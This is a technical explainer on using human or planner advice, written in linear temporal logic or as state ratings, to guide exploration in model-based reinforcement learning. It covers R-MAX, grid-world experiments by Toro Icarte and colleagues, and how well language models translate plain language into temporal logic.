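# Using advice from a human or a planner to guide exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

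## How a learner with a model explores, and what counts as advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. Each action brings a numerical reward and leads to a new situation. Over time, the program has to learn which actions bring the most reward in total. A model-based learner estimates what each action does and what reward it brings, then plans with those estimates. To get the estimates it has to explore, which means taking actions to find out what they do rather than because they already look best. Much exploration is wasted, and some of it does damage. A person who knows the surroundings, or another program, can often point out actions worth trying, and this help is called advice.

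### A grid with a key, a locked door and nails

The running example comes from *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). The learner can move up, down, left or right on a grid, unless a wall blocks it. It picks up a key by stepping on the key's square, and it needs the key to enter a locked door. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that moving onto nails gives −10 and reaching the door with the key gives +1,000. Entering the door ends the episode, and the learner starts again from its first square. The effects of moves are deterministic, but the learner does not know them beforehand.

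A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of the square the learner is on and whether the learner has the key. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is the total reward the learner can expect from following it from a given state onwards. Suppose one route to the key and then the door takes 20 moves and crosses three squares of nails. Its value is 1,000 − 16 − 30 = 954. A 30-move detour that avoids the nails has a value of 1,000 − 29 = 971, so it is better.

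Many learners also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, the 1,000 at the end of the short route is worth about 377 at the start, and the 1,000 at the end of the detour only about 226, so the route over the nails is now better. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example of the same kind of reversal in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, and warn that the choice needs care. Toro Icarte and colleagues set γ to 1, so they do not discount.

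The value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *R* is the expected reward and *T* gives the probability of each next state *s′*. The learner starts without *R* and *T*, and its model is an estimate of them. The simplest model is a table of counts: the estimated probability of *s′* is the number of times *s′* followed, divided by the number of times the learner tried *a* in *s*. In the grid a single try settles the matter. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe what a model buys. In the real world a learner has to carry on from wherever its last action left it, while in a model it can look up any state and action, in any order, as often as it likes.

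### Practice in the model: Dyna-Q

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presents the Dyna family of learners. After each real move, Dyna-Q updates the value of the action it just took and records the outcome in its model. It then draws state-action pairs at random from the model and updates their values too, as if it had just tried them again. For its next real move, it usually chooses the action with the highest value but occasionally tries another.

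This kind of practice greatly reduces the real experience a learner needs. Kaelbling and colleagues report that in a maze of 3,277 states, Q-learning, which learns action values from real moves alone and builds no model, needed 531,000 moves to settle on the best policy. Dyna, with up to 200 practice updates per move, needed 62,000 moves but about six times the computation. Prioritized sweeping, a refinement that practises first where a recent surprise has changed the values most, needed 28,000. All of these learners used the same exploration rule, so the figures measure how well each one used its data and don't show which data a learner should collect.

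Whitehead (1991) pointed out that a learned model is useless during the first trial at a task, because it does not yet contain the reward. Until the learner has opened the door once, no amount of rehearsal with the model will reveal the reward of 1,000.

### Optimism: R-MAX

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) directs the learner to try what it does not know yet. A state-action pair is unknown until the learner has tried that action in that state *C* times. R-MAX adds an imaginary state to the learner's model, in which every action gives the maximum possible reward forever, and assumes that every unknown pair leads directly there. The learner computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it. Once it has tried a pair *C* times, the learner replaces the assumed outcome with the frequencies it has observed, marks the pair as known and plans again.

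The learner always follows its plan and makes no separate decision about when to explore. If the plan will probably reach an unknown pair, the learner gains data, and there are only so many pairs to learn about. If it probably won't, the plan runs through pairs with sound estimates, so it earns roughly what the model predicts. That prediction is at least about as high as the value of the best real policy, because the model's large errors are all overestimates, so the learner is already doing nearly as well as it could. From this argument Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and *T*, the time a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average. The learner must be able to recognise each state and must know the maximum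 reward in advance. They think the result is mainly interesting where every state is reachable from every other, which excludes traps from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes.

A polynomial number of tries can still be very large. The number of tries per pair in the proof contains the term (4*NTR*/ε)³, where *N* is the number of states and *R* the maximum reward. For a grid with 200 states, *T* = 50 and an error of one per cent of the maximum reward, this term alone is more than 10^19. In practice people choose *C* by hand, and *C* = 1 is enough where actions always have the same effect.

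### What unguided exploration costs

In an open room of ten squares by ten, the learner can be on any of 100 squares, with or without the key. That makes 200 states and, with four moves in each, 800 state-action pairs (less a dozen that cannot arise). With *C* = 1, R-MAX has to try each pair once, and also make the moves needed to get from one to the next. With *C* = 5, it has to make 4,000 tries. A plain table carries nothing over from one pair to another, so the learner can take the penalty of 10 eight times for a single square of nails with open floor around it, once from each side without the key and once from each side with it.

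Exploration is much harder on larger maps. Toro Icarte and colleagues generated ten maps of four rooms, each room 25 squares by 25 and containing a key and three cookies. A cookie gave a reward of 10 and disappeared when the learner reached it. Some squares held holes, which gave a reward of -1,000 and ended the episode. A table for such a map has to record which of the four keys and twelve cookies remain. That gives 65,536 combinations for each of 2,500 squares, or over 160 million states. Many of these can never arise, but each cookie the learner picks up still puts it among states it has not seen before. In practice, R-MAX heads for the nearest unknown state-action pair, and on these maps it never reached the last door in 50,000 steps.

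Acting at random can be even worse. Kaelbling and colleagues reproduce an environment from Whitehead in which a random learner needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the goal for the first time, where *n* is the size of the problem. A learner that assumes every untried action leads to the goal needs on the order of *n*² steps. For *n* = 30, ignoring constants, that is about a billion steps for the random learner and 900 for the other.

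Whitehead explains that a learner with no information wanders, and in many tasks more actions lead away from the goal than towards it. For example, someone who fits engine parts together at random mostly makes things worse. If 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance to the goal increase it, each extra step of depth in the state space multiplies the expected search time by about 1.22. Fifty extra steps multiply it by more than 20,000.

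His analysis concerns Q-learning with all values starting at zero and no reward before the goal, and the result depends on those conditions. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a penalty for each action, or a different choice of starting values, is enough to make the search tractable. The grid has a penalty of 1 per move, so a move the learner has already made looks worse than one it has never tried, and it drifts towards what is new. The search still takes a polynomial number of steps, which can be far too many in practice, as the four-room maps show.

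### When there are too many states to count

Moerland and colleagues note that a table grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If the state is a camera image, the learner may never see the same one twice, so counting tries becomes pointless. Recent systems use a neural network as their world model because it can apply what it has learned to similar states. These systems need some other way to detect that a state-action pair is unknown.

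A common exploration reward is disagreement between models. The learner trains several networks on the same experience, each from different random starting weights. Their predictions converge where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce. If three networks all predict that a move ends in column 7, the variance of their predictions is 0. If they predict columns 4, 7 and 10, it is 6. The learner treats this variance as a reward and uses the model to plan towards places where it is high. Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and to ignore randomness. For example, well-trained networks should all predict the same fifty-fifty odds for a coin toss.

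Curiosity alone does not keep a learner safe, as Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) showed in *From Curiosity to Competence*. They simulated learners in a small playground with lava, which kills, and ice, on which moves have random results. The learners received no outside reward, only one of several inner ones. When the model was a table, information gain (how much a transition is expected to improve the model, a close relative of disagreement) led to the most discoveries in 10,000 steps. It also led to many deaths, because the learner kept returning to the ice to perfect its predictions and slid into the lava. With empowerment, a measure of how far the learner's own actions determine what happens next, the learner avoided death but never left its starting place. The sum of the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than information gain alone. The same pattern appeared with a neural world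 model trained on images, but the benefit of combining motives was weaker. These were toy worlds, with five runs per motive for the table-based learner.

### Telling the learner something

Anyone who had seen that playground could have warned the learner in one sentence. The idea of a program that can use such a warning is older than modern reinforcement learning. In the late 1950s, John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by making statements to it, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can be capable of learning it. He preferred statements of fact to commands, partly because the order of facts matters less and afterthoughts are easier to add. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, applied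 the idea to a Q-learner, which builds no model. An observer watched the learner and occasionally wrote a suggestion as a short program of instructions. Their method inserted this program into the neural network that estimated the value of actions, and further learning refined it. Good advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training it came. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead advised a model-based learner, using statements about states. They wrote these in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "first the key, then the door".

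Advice here means a recommendation that may be incomplete, suboptimal or wrong, so the learner is allowed to depart from it. The same sentence can also be used in other ways, and an error in it then has different consequences.

If "Never step on nails" is a constraint, the learner cannot break it, so it will never earn the 1,000 when a row of nails cuts off the key. A learner given the same words as advice tries the other squares first and eventually crosses the nails.

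If "Get the key, then go to the door" describes the task, any route that does so counts as success, and a learner that minimises its moves will take the 20-move route worth 954 over the detour worth 971. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw this early in training, when the learner found the quickest way to satisfy the advice and lost reward on the nails. The learner later corrected itself because the sentence was only advice.

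An adviser may also reward the learner for following a hint, which changes what the learner maximises. Suppose the adviser adds 5 each time the learner steps onto a square next to the key. Stepping off and on again loses 2 and gains 5, so without discounting, 334 rounds of this are worth more than the door. Whitehead's design for a learner with an outside critic partly avoids this problem. It keeps the critic's rewards in a separate tally, which biases the choice of action and fades when the critic stops giving rewards. It learns action values only from the environment's rewards.

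How much harm a wrong adviser does depends on the form the help takes. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried deliberately bad advice, telling the learner to visit every nail. The learner did so at first, but slowly converged on the best policy because it keeps seeking unknown state-action pairs for as long as it can reach any. Advice changes the order in which it tries them and can slow the whole process, but doesn't rule any out. Their proof covers only worlds in which actions always have the same effect. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had claimed near-optimal behaviour when actions have chance effects as well. In the 2018 paper, they say only that they expect this and call for further investigation.

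The freedom to depart from advice can harm the learner when the adviser is right. A learner told to avoid holes will still walk into them once it has run out of other unknown state-action pairs to try. In the grid, it then receives a penalty of 1,000 and starts again. A physical robot may not be able to start again, so a correct constraint would be more useful to it than the same instruction given as advice.

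## Stating advice in terms the learner can use

The learner in the grid starts with squares, four moves and a stream of rewards. None of these corresponds to the word "key", so the learner cannot yet use the advice "get the key, then go to the door". Toro Icarte and colleagues add a vocabulary that adviser and learner share, a way to tell which facts hold in which state, and a rough idea of how to make each fact true.

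### Vocabulary, labels and a sense of direction

The vocabulary contains a name for each object (key, door, nail1 and so on) and a single relation, *at*. The fact at(key) means that the learner is on the key's square. A labelling function lists the facts that hold in any given state. In the grid, it only has to compare coordinates. A robot with a camera would need a program that recognises keys in images, and any recognition mistakes would distort the advice.

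The vocabulary limits what the adviser can talk about. The learner's state records whether it has the key, but the vocabulary has no word for this, so the adviser has to describe an order of visits instead, with the key's square first and the door's square later.

The learner also needs to know which moves lead towards making a fact true. Toro Icarte and colleagues give it a function that estimates, for each possible move, how many further moves it would need before the fact holds. For at(key), they count the rows and columns between the learner and the key, then subtract 1 if the move points towards the key and add 1 if it doesn't. If the learner is three squares to the left of the key, the estimate is 2 for moving right and 4 for moving left. For "not at nail1", the estimate is 1 if the move leads onto that nail and 0 otherwise. When two facts must hold together, the learner takes the larger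 estimate, and when either is enough, it takes the smaller. The function ignores walls, but the estimates can be crude because they only rank what to try, and the learner finds the walls for itself.

### Linear temporal logic

Advice such as "first the key, then the door" describes a whole episode, and no single state can satisfy it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. It joins facts with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators that refer to time:

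- ○*p* ("next"): *p* holds one step from now.
- ◇*p* ("eventually"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- □*p* ("always"): *p* holds now and at every later step.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that.

Suppose an episode takes the learner through six states: bare floor, bare floor, the key, a nail, bare floor and the door. At the start, ○at(key) is false because the second state is bare floor, while ◇at(key) is true because the learner reaches the key later. The formula □¬at(nail) is false because of the fourth state, but it would be true if the episode began at the fifth. The formula ¬at(nail) U at(key) is true because the learner reaches the key before the nail.

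With these operators, an adviser can write three pieces of advice for the grid:

| Advice | Formula |
|---|---|
| Get the key. | ◇at(key) |
| Get the key, then go to the door. | ◇(at(key) ∧ ○◇at(door)) |
| Never step on nails. | □(¬at(nail1) ∧ ¬at(nail2) ∧ …) |

The second formula means that the learner is at the key at some point and at the door at some later step. The ○ prevents a single step from counting for both, though it makes no difference in the grid because the key and the door are on different squares. The six-state episode satisfies the first two formulas and violates the third. The adviser can combine several pieces of advice by joining them with ∧.

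### What each form asks of the adviser

Unlike advice in most earlier languages, these formulas don't refer to actions. Maclin and Shavlik's advisers wrote if-then rules and loops that recommended actions. Krening and colleagues (2016) turned plain-language advice into pairs of an object and an action to encourage or discourage. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) used "policy sketches", which list the subgoals of a task in order.

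| Form | Example | What the adviser must know | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | If the key is to your left, move left | The right move in each kind of situation | Goals to which the adviser knows no route |
| Warnings about objects | Don't walk into nails | Which actions go badly with which objects | Distant goals and the order of events |
| Ordered subgoals | Key, door | The stages of the task | Prohibitions, and goals in any order |
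| Temporal formulas | ◇(at(key) ∧ ○◇at(door)) | Which facts matter and when, and the notation | How much each fact matters, and how sure the adviser is |
| Ratings of states | Square [1,1]: −2 | Which particular states are good or bad | The order of events, unless the state records it |

The advice "eventually get the key" is hard to express as an if-then rule about single actions. "If the key is to your left, move left" works on open floor, but a learner that follows it literally will walk repeatedly into any wall in the way. To fix the rule, the adviser has to find a way round the wall and add a rule for every turn, which is the route-finding the learner was supposed to do. The formula ◇at(key) requires no route and stays the same when the walls move.

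A list of subgoals also avoids naming moves, but it forces an order on the learner. "Collect all three cookies" can become any of six lists, and the adviser has to pick one without knowing which gives the shortest route. The temporal formula ◇at(cookie1) ∧ ◇at(cookie2) ∧ ◇at(cookie3) leaves the order open. "Never step on nails" cannot be a subgoal, because the learner never completes it.

Temporal formulas cannot express how bad an outcome is or how sure the adviser is. Toro Icarte and colleagues' formula for avoiding nails and holes forbids both equally, although the penalty is 10 for a nail and 1,000 for a hole. An adviser who only suspects that a corridor is a dead end has to write the same formula as one who knows it is.

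### Ratings with a degree of uncertainty

Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let advisers rate states and attach an uncertainty to each rating. Their model-free learner keeps a table with the probability of each move on each square, and with experience it raises the probabilities of moves that lead to reward. The advice changes these probabilities before the first episode.

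The test environment is Frozen Lake, a grid in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward. The adviser writes down a square and a rating from −2 to +2, for example "[1,1], −2" for a hole. Dagenais and David argue that such a judgement shouldn't be stored as an ordinary probability, because 0.5 could mean either even odds or that the adviser doesn't know. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion divides a total weight of 1 between belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume when there is neither belief nor disbelief, and it is 0.25 here because there are four moves to choose from.

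People find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, so the method can derive it from the adviser's distance to the square being rated. On a four-by-four lake with the adviser in one corner, the opposite corner is six moves away and has uncertainty *u* = 1, while a hole three moves away has *u* = 0.5. The adviser's rating divides the remaining weight, 1 − *u*, between belief *b* and disbelief *d*. A rating of −2 assigns it all to disbelief, +2 assigns it all to belief, and +1 assigns three quarters to belief. If the adviser rates the hole −2, the opinion about it is *b* = 0, *d* = 0.5, *u* = 0.5.

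The method combines this opinion with the probability *p* of every move that leads onto the rated square. Subjective logic offers several rules for combining opinions. The one that Dagenais and David chose simplifies here to

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-b)}$$

For a move into the hole, *p* = 0.25 becomes 0.125/0.875, or about 0.143. The four probabilities on that square no longer add up to 1, so the method rescales them, to 0.16 for the move into the hole and 0.28 for each of the others. A rating of +2 for the goal, with the same uncertainty, raises the probability of stepping onto it from 0.25 to 0.4, or about 0.35 after rescaling.

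With *u* = 1, both *b* and *d* are zero and the formula leaves *p* unchanged, as it should. But a rating of 0 also leaves *p* unchanged, however certain the adviser is, because it makes *b* and *d* equal. So "I don't know" and "I'm sure this square is neither good nor bad" have the same effect on the learner, even though subjective logic was chosen partly to separate ignorance from even odds. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty turns a warning into a constraint, because it sets the probability to exactly zero and a learner that draws its moves from the table will then never make that move.

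Dagenais and David ran their main experiments on a lake of 12 by 12 squares, about a fifth of which were holes. They repeated each experiment 30 times, and each learner played 10,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of episodes in which the learner reached the goal. Without advice, the average was 607.

| Uncertainty *u* | Program rates every square | Program rates holes and goal | Person rates 10% of squares | Person rates 5% of squares |
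|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

A person who rated about 14 of the 144 squares did nearly as well as a program that rated them all, as long as the uncertainty was low. Dagenais and David also tried pairs of advisers who each rated a tenth of the squares and were less certain about squares farther from them. The learner succeeded 7,552 times with one adviser at the start and one at the goal, but only 4,925 times with the advisers in the other two corners. The second arrangement did worse because the advice was least certain around the start and the goal, where it mattered most.

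Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain opinions help, but their experiments support the narrower claim that correct advice helps even when the method gives it less weight. The advisers marked the holes and the goal correctly at every level of uncertainty, and a higher *u* only reduced the weight of their advice. Someone who is really unsure is sometimes wrong, but the experiments include no wrong ratings of holes. They also tried out advising strategies themselves, which they list as a threat to validity, and the reported figures come from one map.

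### From plain language to a formula

Almost anyone can rate a square from −2 to +2, but few people can write temporal logic reliably. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before. The study was prompted by a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, apparently without the speaker or the rest of the audience noticing. Participants made more errors when translating English into LTL than when reading formulas or checking them against sequences of states.

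Language models can now do much of this translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct if exactly the same sequences satisfy it and a reference formula, so ¬◇at(nail) is as good as □¬at(nail). Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2 per cent of commands for a mine rover, 91.0 per cent of instructions for a robot that visits places and carries objects, and 74.0 per cent of sentences about coloured regions, many of which had one condition nested inside another. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 2.5 percentage points lower on each set. The advice for the grid is as simple as the easier rover commands.

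Translation is much less accurate for complex formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas of varying size, with placeholders instead of real facts. The best of their five models, Claude Opus 4.7, got about 68 per cent right, and all five did worse as the formulas grew. When the sentences described a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 fell to 48 per cent, because it also had to match phrases to regions on the map. The 74.0 per cent that Schön and colleagues report for Opus 5.5 comes from the same collection of sentences, but they used a different selection and different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the newer model.

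A robot without a network connection cannot call such large models, so Schön and colleagues trained a small one to answer fixed questions about an instruction, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and which one. An ordinary program then assembles the formula from the answers, so the result always follows the rules of LTL. The system translated 95.4 per cent of the rover commands correctly and took just over a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

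A formula can follow the rules of LTL and still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a purpose-built system whose output was well formed 93.7 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8 per cent of the time. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) checked 450 formulas from six slightly older models by hand. In 32 formulas the model had left out part of the sentence, in 29 it had defined a fact badly, and in 18 it had dropped a temporal operator. Another 23 could be true even when the requirement was broken. For example, one requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. A model wrote that the override is allowed if neither condition holds, which does not forbid it when one does. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless"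 as a plain "not" where the requirement meant "until". Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model the list of facts in advance, which is easy for the grid because its vocabulary is already fixed.

An adviser who watches the learner may not notice such an error. Suppose a model translates "stay off the nails" as ◇¬at(nail), which uses "eventually" instead of "always". The learner satisfies this formula on its first square because there is no nail there. The advice then has no effect, and the learner seems to the adviser to be ignoring it.

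The remedy is to translate the formula back into plain language and show it to the adviser. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules rather than a language model, so that the wording follows the formula exactly. The user must confirm the translation before the robot acts. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) measured how much such a step helps. They used signal temporal logic, a logic related to LTL that includes time limits and numerical measurements. In one case, a user asked for a projector blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The system restated this as the blind being closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user objected, and the system's second formula was right.

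This loop raised the accuracy of strong models on 500 expert-written requirements from about 89 per cent to between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent. Most of the gain disappeared when the models were only told to try again, so it came from the content of the corrections. A very small model improved only from 6.8 to 7.8 per cent because it could not use the corrections.

In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), an automatic judge scores how well the restatement matches the original sentence, and the system withholds the formula if the score is too low. In the paper's examples, a translation scoring 95 out of 100 passed and one scoring 68 did not. This check can catch a bad translation, but not an original sentence that fails to express what the adviser wanted. Ye and Yin point out that people often leave out a time limit or a condition and notice only when they see the consequence spelled out.

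A careful adviser can approve a restatement of their advice and still be misunderstood, because "Reach the key at some point" reads correctly even if the labelling function labels the wrong square as the key's location.

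## Using advice to decide what to explore first

Plain R-MAX goes to the nearest unknown state-action pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues change which unknown pair the learner goes to next and leave the rest of R-MAX almost unchanged. The learner works out which part of the advice it still has to satisfy, then scores each unknown pair by how far it is from satisfying that part. It also marks the pairs that look likely to break the advice. Then it goes to the unmarked pair with the lowest score.

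### Tracking progress with automata

A temporal formula describes a whole episode, but the learner has to choose its next move partway through. To track what remains to be done, it converts the formula into a finite automaton, a small diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition that a single square can meet. Whenever the learner moves, the automaton follows every arrow whose condition holds on the new square. An episode satisfies the formula if the automaton can finish in a state marked as accepting.

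The automaton for "get the key, then go to the door" has states *u*0, *u*1 and *u*2, where *u*2 is accepting. Moving from *u*0 to *u*1 requires at(key), and moving from *u*1 to *u*2 requires at(door). The automaton can also stay in any state without meeting a condition. On the key's square it can therefore move from *u*0 to *u*1 or stay in *u*0, and the learner keeps both possibilities as a set. The automaton for "never step on nails" can stay in *v*0 or move to the accepting state *v*1, but both require a square without a nail.

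The six-state episode from the previous section moves the two automata as follows:

| Learner's square | Key, then door | No nails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare floor (start) | {*u*0} | {*v*0} |
| Bare floor | {*u*0} | {*v*0, *v*1} |
| Key | {*u*0, *u*1} | {*v*0, *v*1} |
| Nail | {*u*0, *u*1} | empty, so restored to {*v*0, *v*1} |
| Bare floor | {*u*0, *u*1} | {*v*0, *v*1} |
| Door | {*u*0, *u*1, *u*2} | {*v*0, *v*1} |

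When the learner steps on a nail, the second automaton has no transition to follow. Nothing the learner does later can satisfy the formula, because it has already broken the "never" condition. But it should still avoid other nails, so it restores the previous set of states and continues.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a translation system by Baier and McIlraith that produces several small automata instead of one large one. This requires far fewer states when the advice has many independent parts. For example, advice to collect twelve cookies becomes twelve tiny automata, whereas a single deterministic automaton would need 4,096 states to record which cookies the learner has reached.

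In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) track progress on a task without automata, partly because building them takes so much computation. Their method labels every part of the task's LTL formula as true, false or still open at each step. If the task is to collect keys A and B, taking A first leaves a different record from taking B first. A learner could use these records to look for new ways of doing the task. So far they have published the theory and a small example, but no exploration experiments.

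### Scores and warnings

The learner uses the current automaton states to build two formulas about single squares. One of them, the guidance formula, joins the conditions on all useful arrows with "or". An arrow is useful if it starts in a non-accepting state and leads towards an accepting state without passing through its starting state again. At the beginning of the episode, the guidance formula is at(key).

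The warning formula is true of a square if every automaton has at least one arrow to follow there. The key-and-door automaton always has one because of its unconditional loops, so the formula reduces to "no nail here".

The learner then applies its background-knowledge function, the rough estimate *h* of how many further moves it needs to make a fact true. With $\hat\varphi$ for the guidance formula and $\hat\varphi_w$ for the warning formula, the score of action *a* in state *s* and the set of actions that carry a warning are

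$$\hat h(s,a)=h(s,a,\hat\varphi),\qquad W(s)=\{a : h(s,a,\hat\varphi_w)\neq 0\}$$

Suppose the learner stands on open floor with the key three squares to its right. As before, moving right scores 2 and moving left scores 4. Moving up or down also scores 4, because neither is towards the key. No move carries a warning, so if all four are unknown, the learner moves right.

Suppose there is a nail on the first square to the right. The score for moving right is still 2, but the estimate for "not at this nail" is 1, so the move has a warning. The other three moves tie on 4 with no warning, and the learner picks one of them. If it goes up, moving right then scores 3, and so does moving back down, because the key is now one row below. The learner may waste a couple of moves by going back down, but once it has tried that move, moving right along the upper row has the lowest score of any move it can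 reach without a warning. It goes right along that row and comes down on the far side of the nail. Without wasted moves, the route takes five moves and has a total penalty of 5, compared with 12 for the straight line over the nail.

Under this definition, the first automaton is in both *u*0 and *u*1 once the learner has the key, so the guidance formula becomes "at(key) or at(door)", and each pair gets the smaller of the two estimates. If the key's old square keeps its label, unexplored pairs around it still score well, even though the learner no longer needs to go there. An implementation has to remove the label when the learner picks up the key, or the learner will search that neighbourhood again before it heads for the door.

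### The changed R-MAX rule

The full algorithm takes the advice, the labelling function, the background-knowledge function, the number of tries *C* after which a pair counts as known, and a training budget of *N* moves. It then works like this:

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown.
2. Among the unknown pairs the learner can reach through its model, set aside those that carry a warning. From the rest, take the pairs with the lowest score, and go to the closest of these.
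3. If every reachable unknown pair carries a warning, go to the closest of those with the lowest score anyway.
4. Record the outcome of each move. When the learner has tried a pair *C* times, mark it as known.
5. Start a new episode when the present one ends, or when the learner can no longer reach any unknown pair from where it is.
6. After *N* moves, compute the best policy for the learned model.

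The learner uses distance only to break ties between pairs with the same score, so it will walk past dozens of unknown pairs to reach one that points more directly at the key.

The learner records rewards in steps 2 to 5 but does not try to earn them until step 6, when it computes its final policy. Plain R-MAX behaves in much the same way in practice, so the advice changes only the order in which the learner explores.

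### What the theorem guarantees

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that if actions are deterministic, then whatever the advice, the algorithm returns an optimal policy whenever its budget of moves is large enough.

The proof does not depend on the advice. In a deterministic world, a single try reveals exactly what an action does, so the model is correct for every known pair, even with *C* = 1. The learner plans a route to an unknown pair whenever it can reach one. Because there are finitely many pairs, it eventually knows every pair that it can reach from the start. It can then solve the model exactly, and the solution is optimal in the real grid.

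The theorem doesn't specify *N*₀, but the same argument gives a crude upper bound, because the shortest route to an unknown state-action pair never has to visit a state twice. A 25-by-50 grid has at most 2,500 states, counting each square with and without the key, and 10,000 pairs. If each pair took 2,500 moves to reach, the total would be 25 million. The real number is far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that good advice lowers it.

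This argument does not hold when actions can fail. If a move fails one time in five and *C* = 1, the learner records failure as the certain effect of about a fifth of the pairs. A larger *C* reduces these errors but does not eliminate them, so a proof would have to show that the remaining errors do little harm. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved this for R-MAX, but their proof requires the learner to follow the best policy for an optimistic model, whereas the advised learner goes wherever the score is lowest.

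The drawback of the guarantee is that a warning only postpones a fall into a hole. On the random maps described below, a room of 625 squares contains about 69 holes, and the learner can enter each from about three sides. If it finished exploring one room, it would fall more than 200 times for each combination of keys and cookies still on the map.

Whether the falls happen in practice depends on the size of the map and how many moves the learner has. The first of those rooms has a key and three cookies, which gives 16 combinations and about 24,000 pairs without a warning. The other three rooms add more pairs, and walking between pairs also uses up moves. A learner with 50,000 moves will therefore probably run out of moves before it runs out of safe things to try. On a small map, or with many more moves, it will fall. Ruling out falls requires a different method, such as letting the learner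 ask a mentor before it acts. The learner also can't use the score to skip a pair for good, because the score only ranks pairs and, unlike a reliable bound on a pair's value, doesn't show that the pair is worthless.

### The nail room

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested the method on a 25 by 50 version of the grid with one key, one door and many nails. They ran 20 trials for each piece of advice. After every 100 training moves they computed the best policy from the current model, ignoring unknown pairs, and measured its reward. They report the median over the trials, scaled so that 1 stands for the best policy found on the map. The advice was one of the following:

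- get the key
- get the key, then go to the door
- avoid nails and holes
- get the key, then go to the door, and avoid nails and holes
- visit every nail.

With useful advice, the learner quickly found a policy that followed the advice, then improved slowly until the policy was optimal. The worse the advice, the worse the early results, but the learner told to visit every nail still recovered. In the 2017 version of the work, Toro Icarte and colleagues mention similar results from another test of misleading advice, on a different map, where the advice sent the learner far from any optimal route.

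Plain R-MAX did badly at first, but it reached the optimal policy sooner than the learners with the advice "get the key" or "get the key, then go to the door", even though both pieces of advice are correct. To explain this, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning the model quickly by exploring whatever is nearby and moving towards the places that the advice recommends.

The trade-off arises because the learner has to walk to each pair it tries. A learner that always takes the nearest unknown pair explores the area around it as it goes, so most new pairs take little more than one move. The advised learner heads for the key and leaves unexplored patches on both sides of its path. It may need to know those patches to find the optimal route, and each one now requires a return trip. Advice is therefore most useful to someone who needs a decent policy soon. If the learner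 has time to explore the whole map and only the final policy counts, correct advice can slow it down.

### The ten random maps

On larger maps, the learner does not have time to explore everything. The second experiment used the ten four-room maps on which plain R-MAX never reached the last door in 50,000 moves. Nails, holes and walls each had a one in nine chance of occupying any given square. The keys and cookies were then placed at random in squares the learner could reach. For each piece of advice, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran five trials per map and took the median over all 50.

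The advice "for every key, get it and then go to a door" also failed. The learner always fell into a hole before it reached its target. The advice draws the learner along straight lines, and only about one in nineteen straight lines across 25 random squares misses every hole. The learner remembers each fall only until it picks up a cookie, because it then enters new states in which it has no record of the hole.

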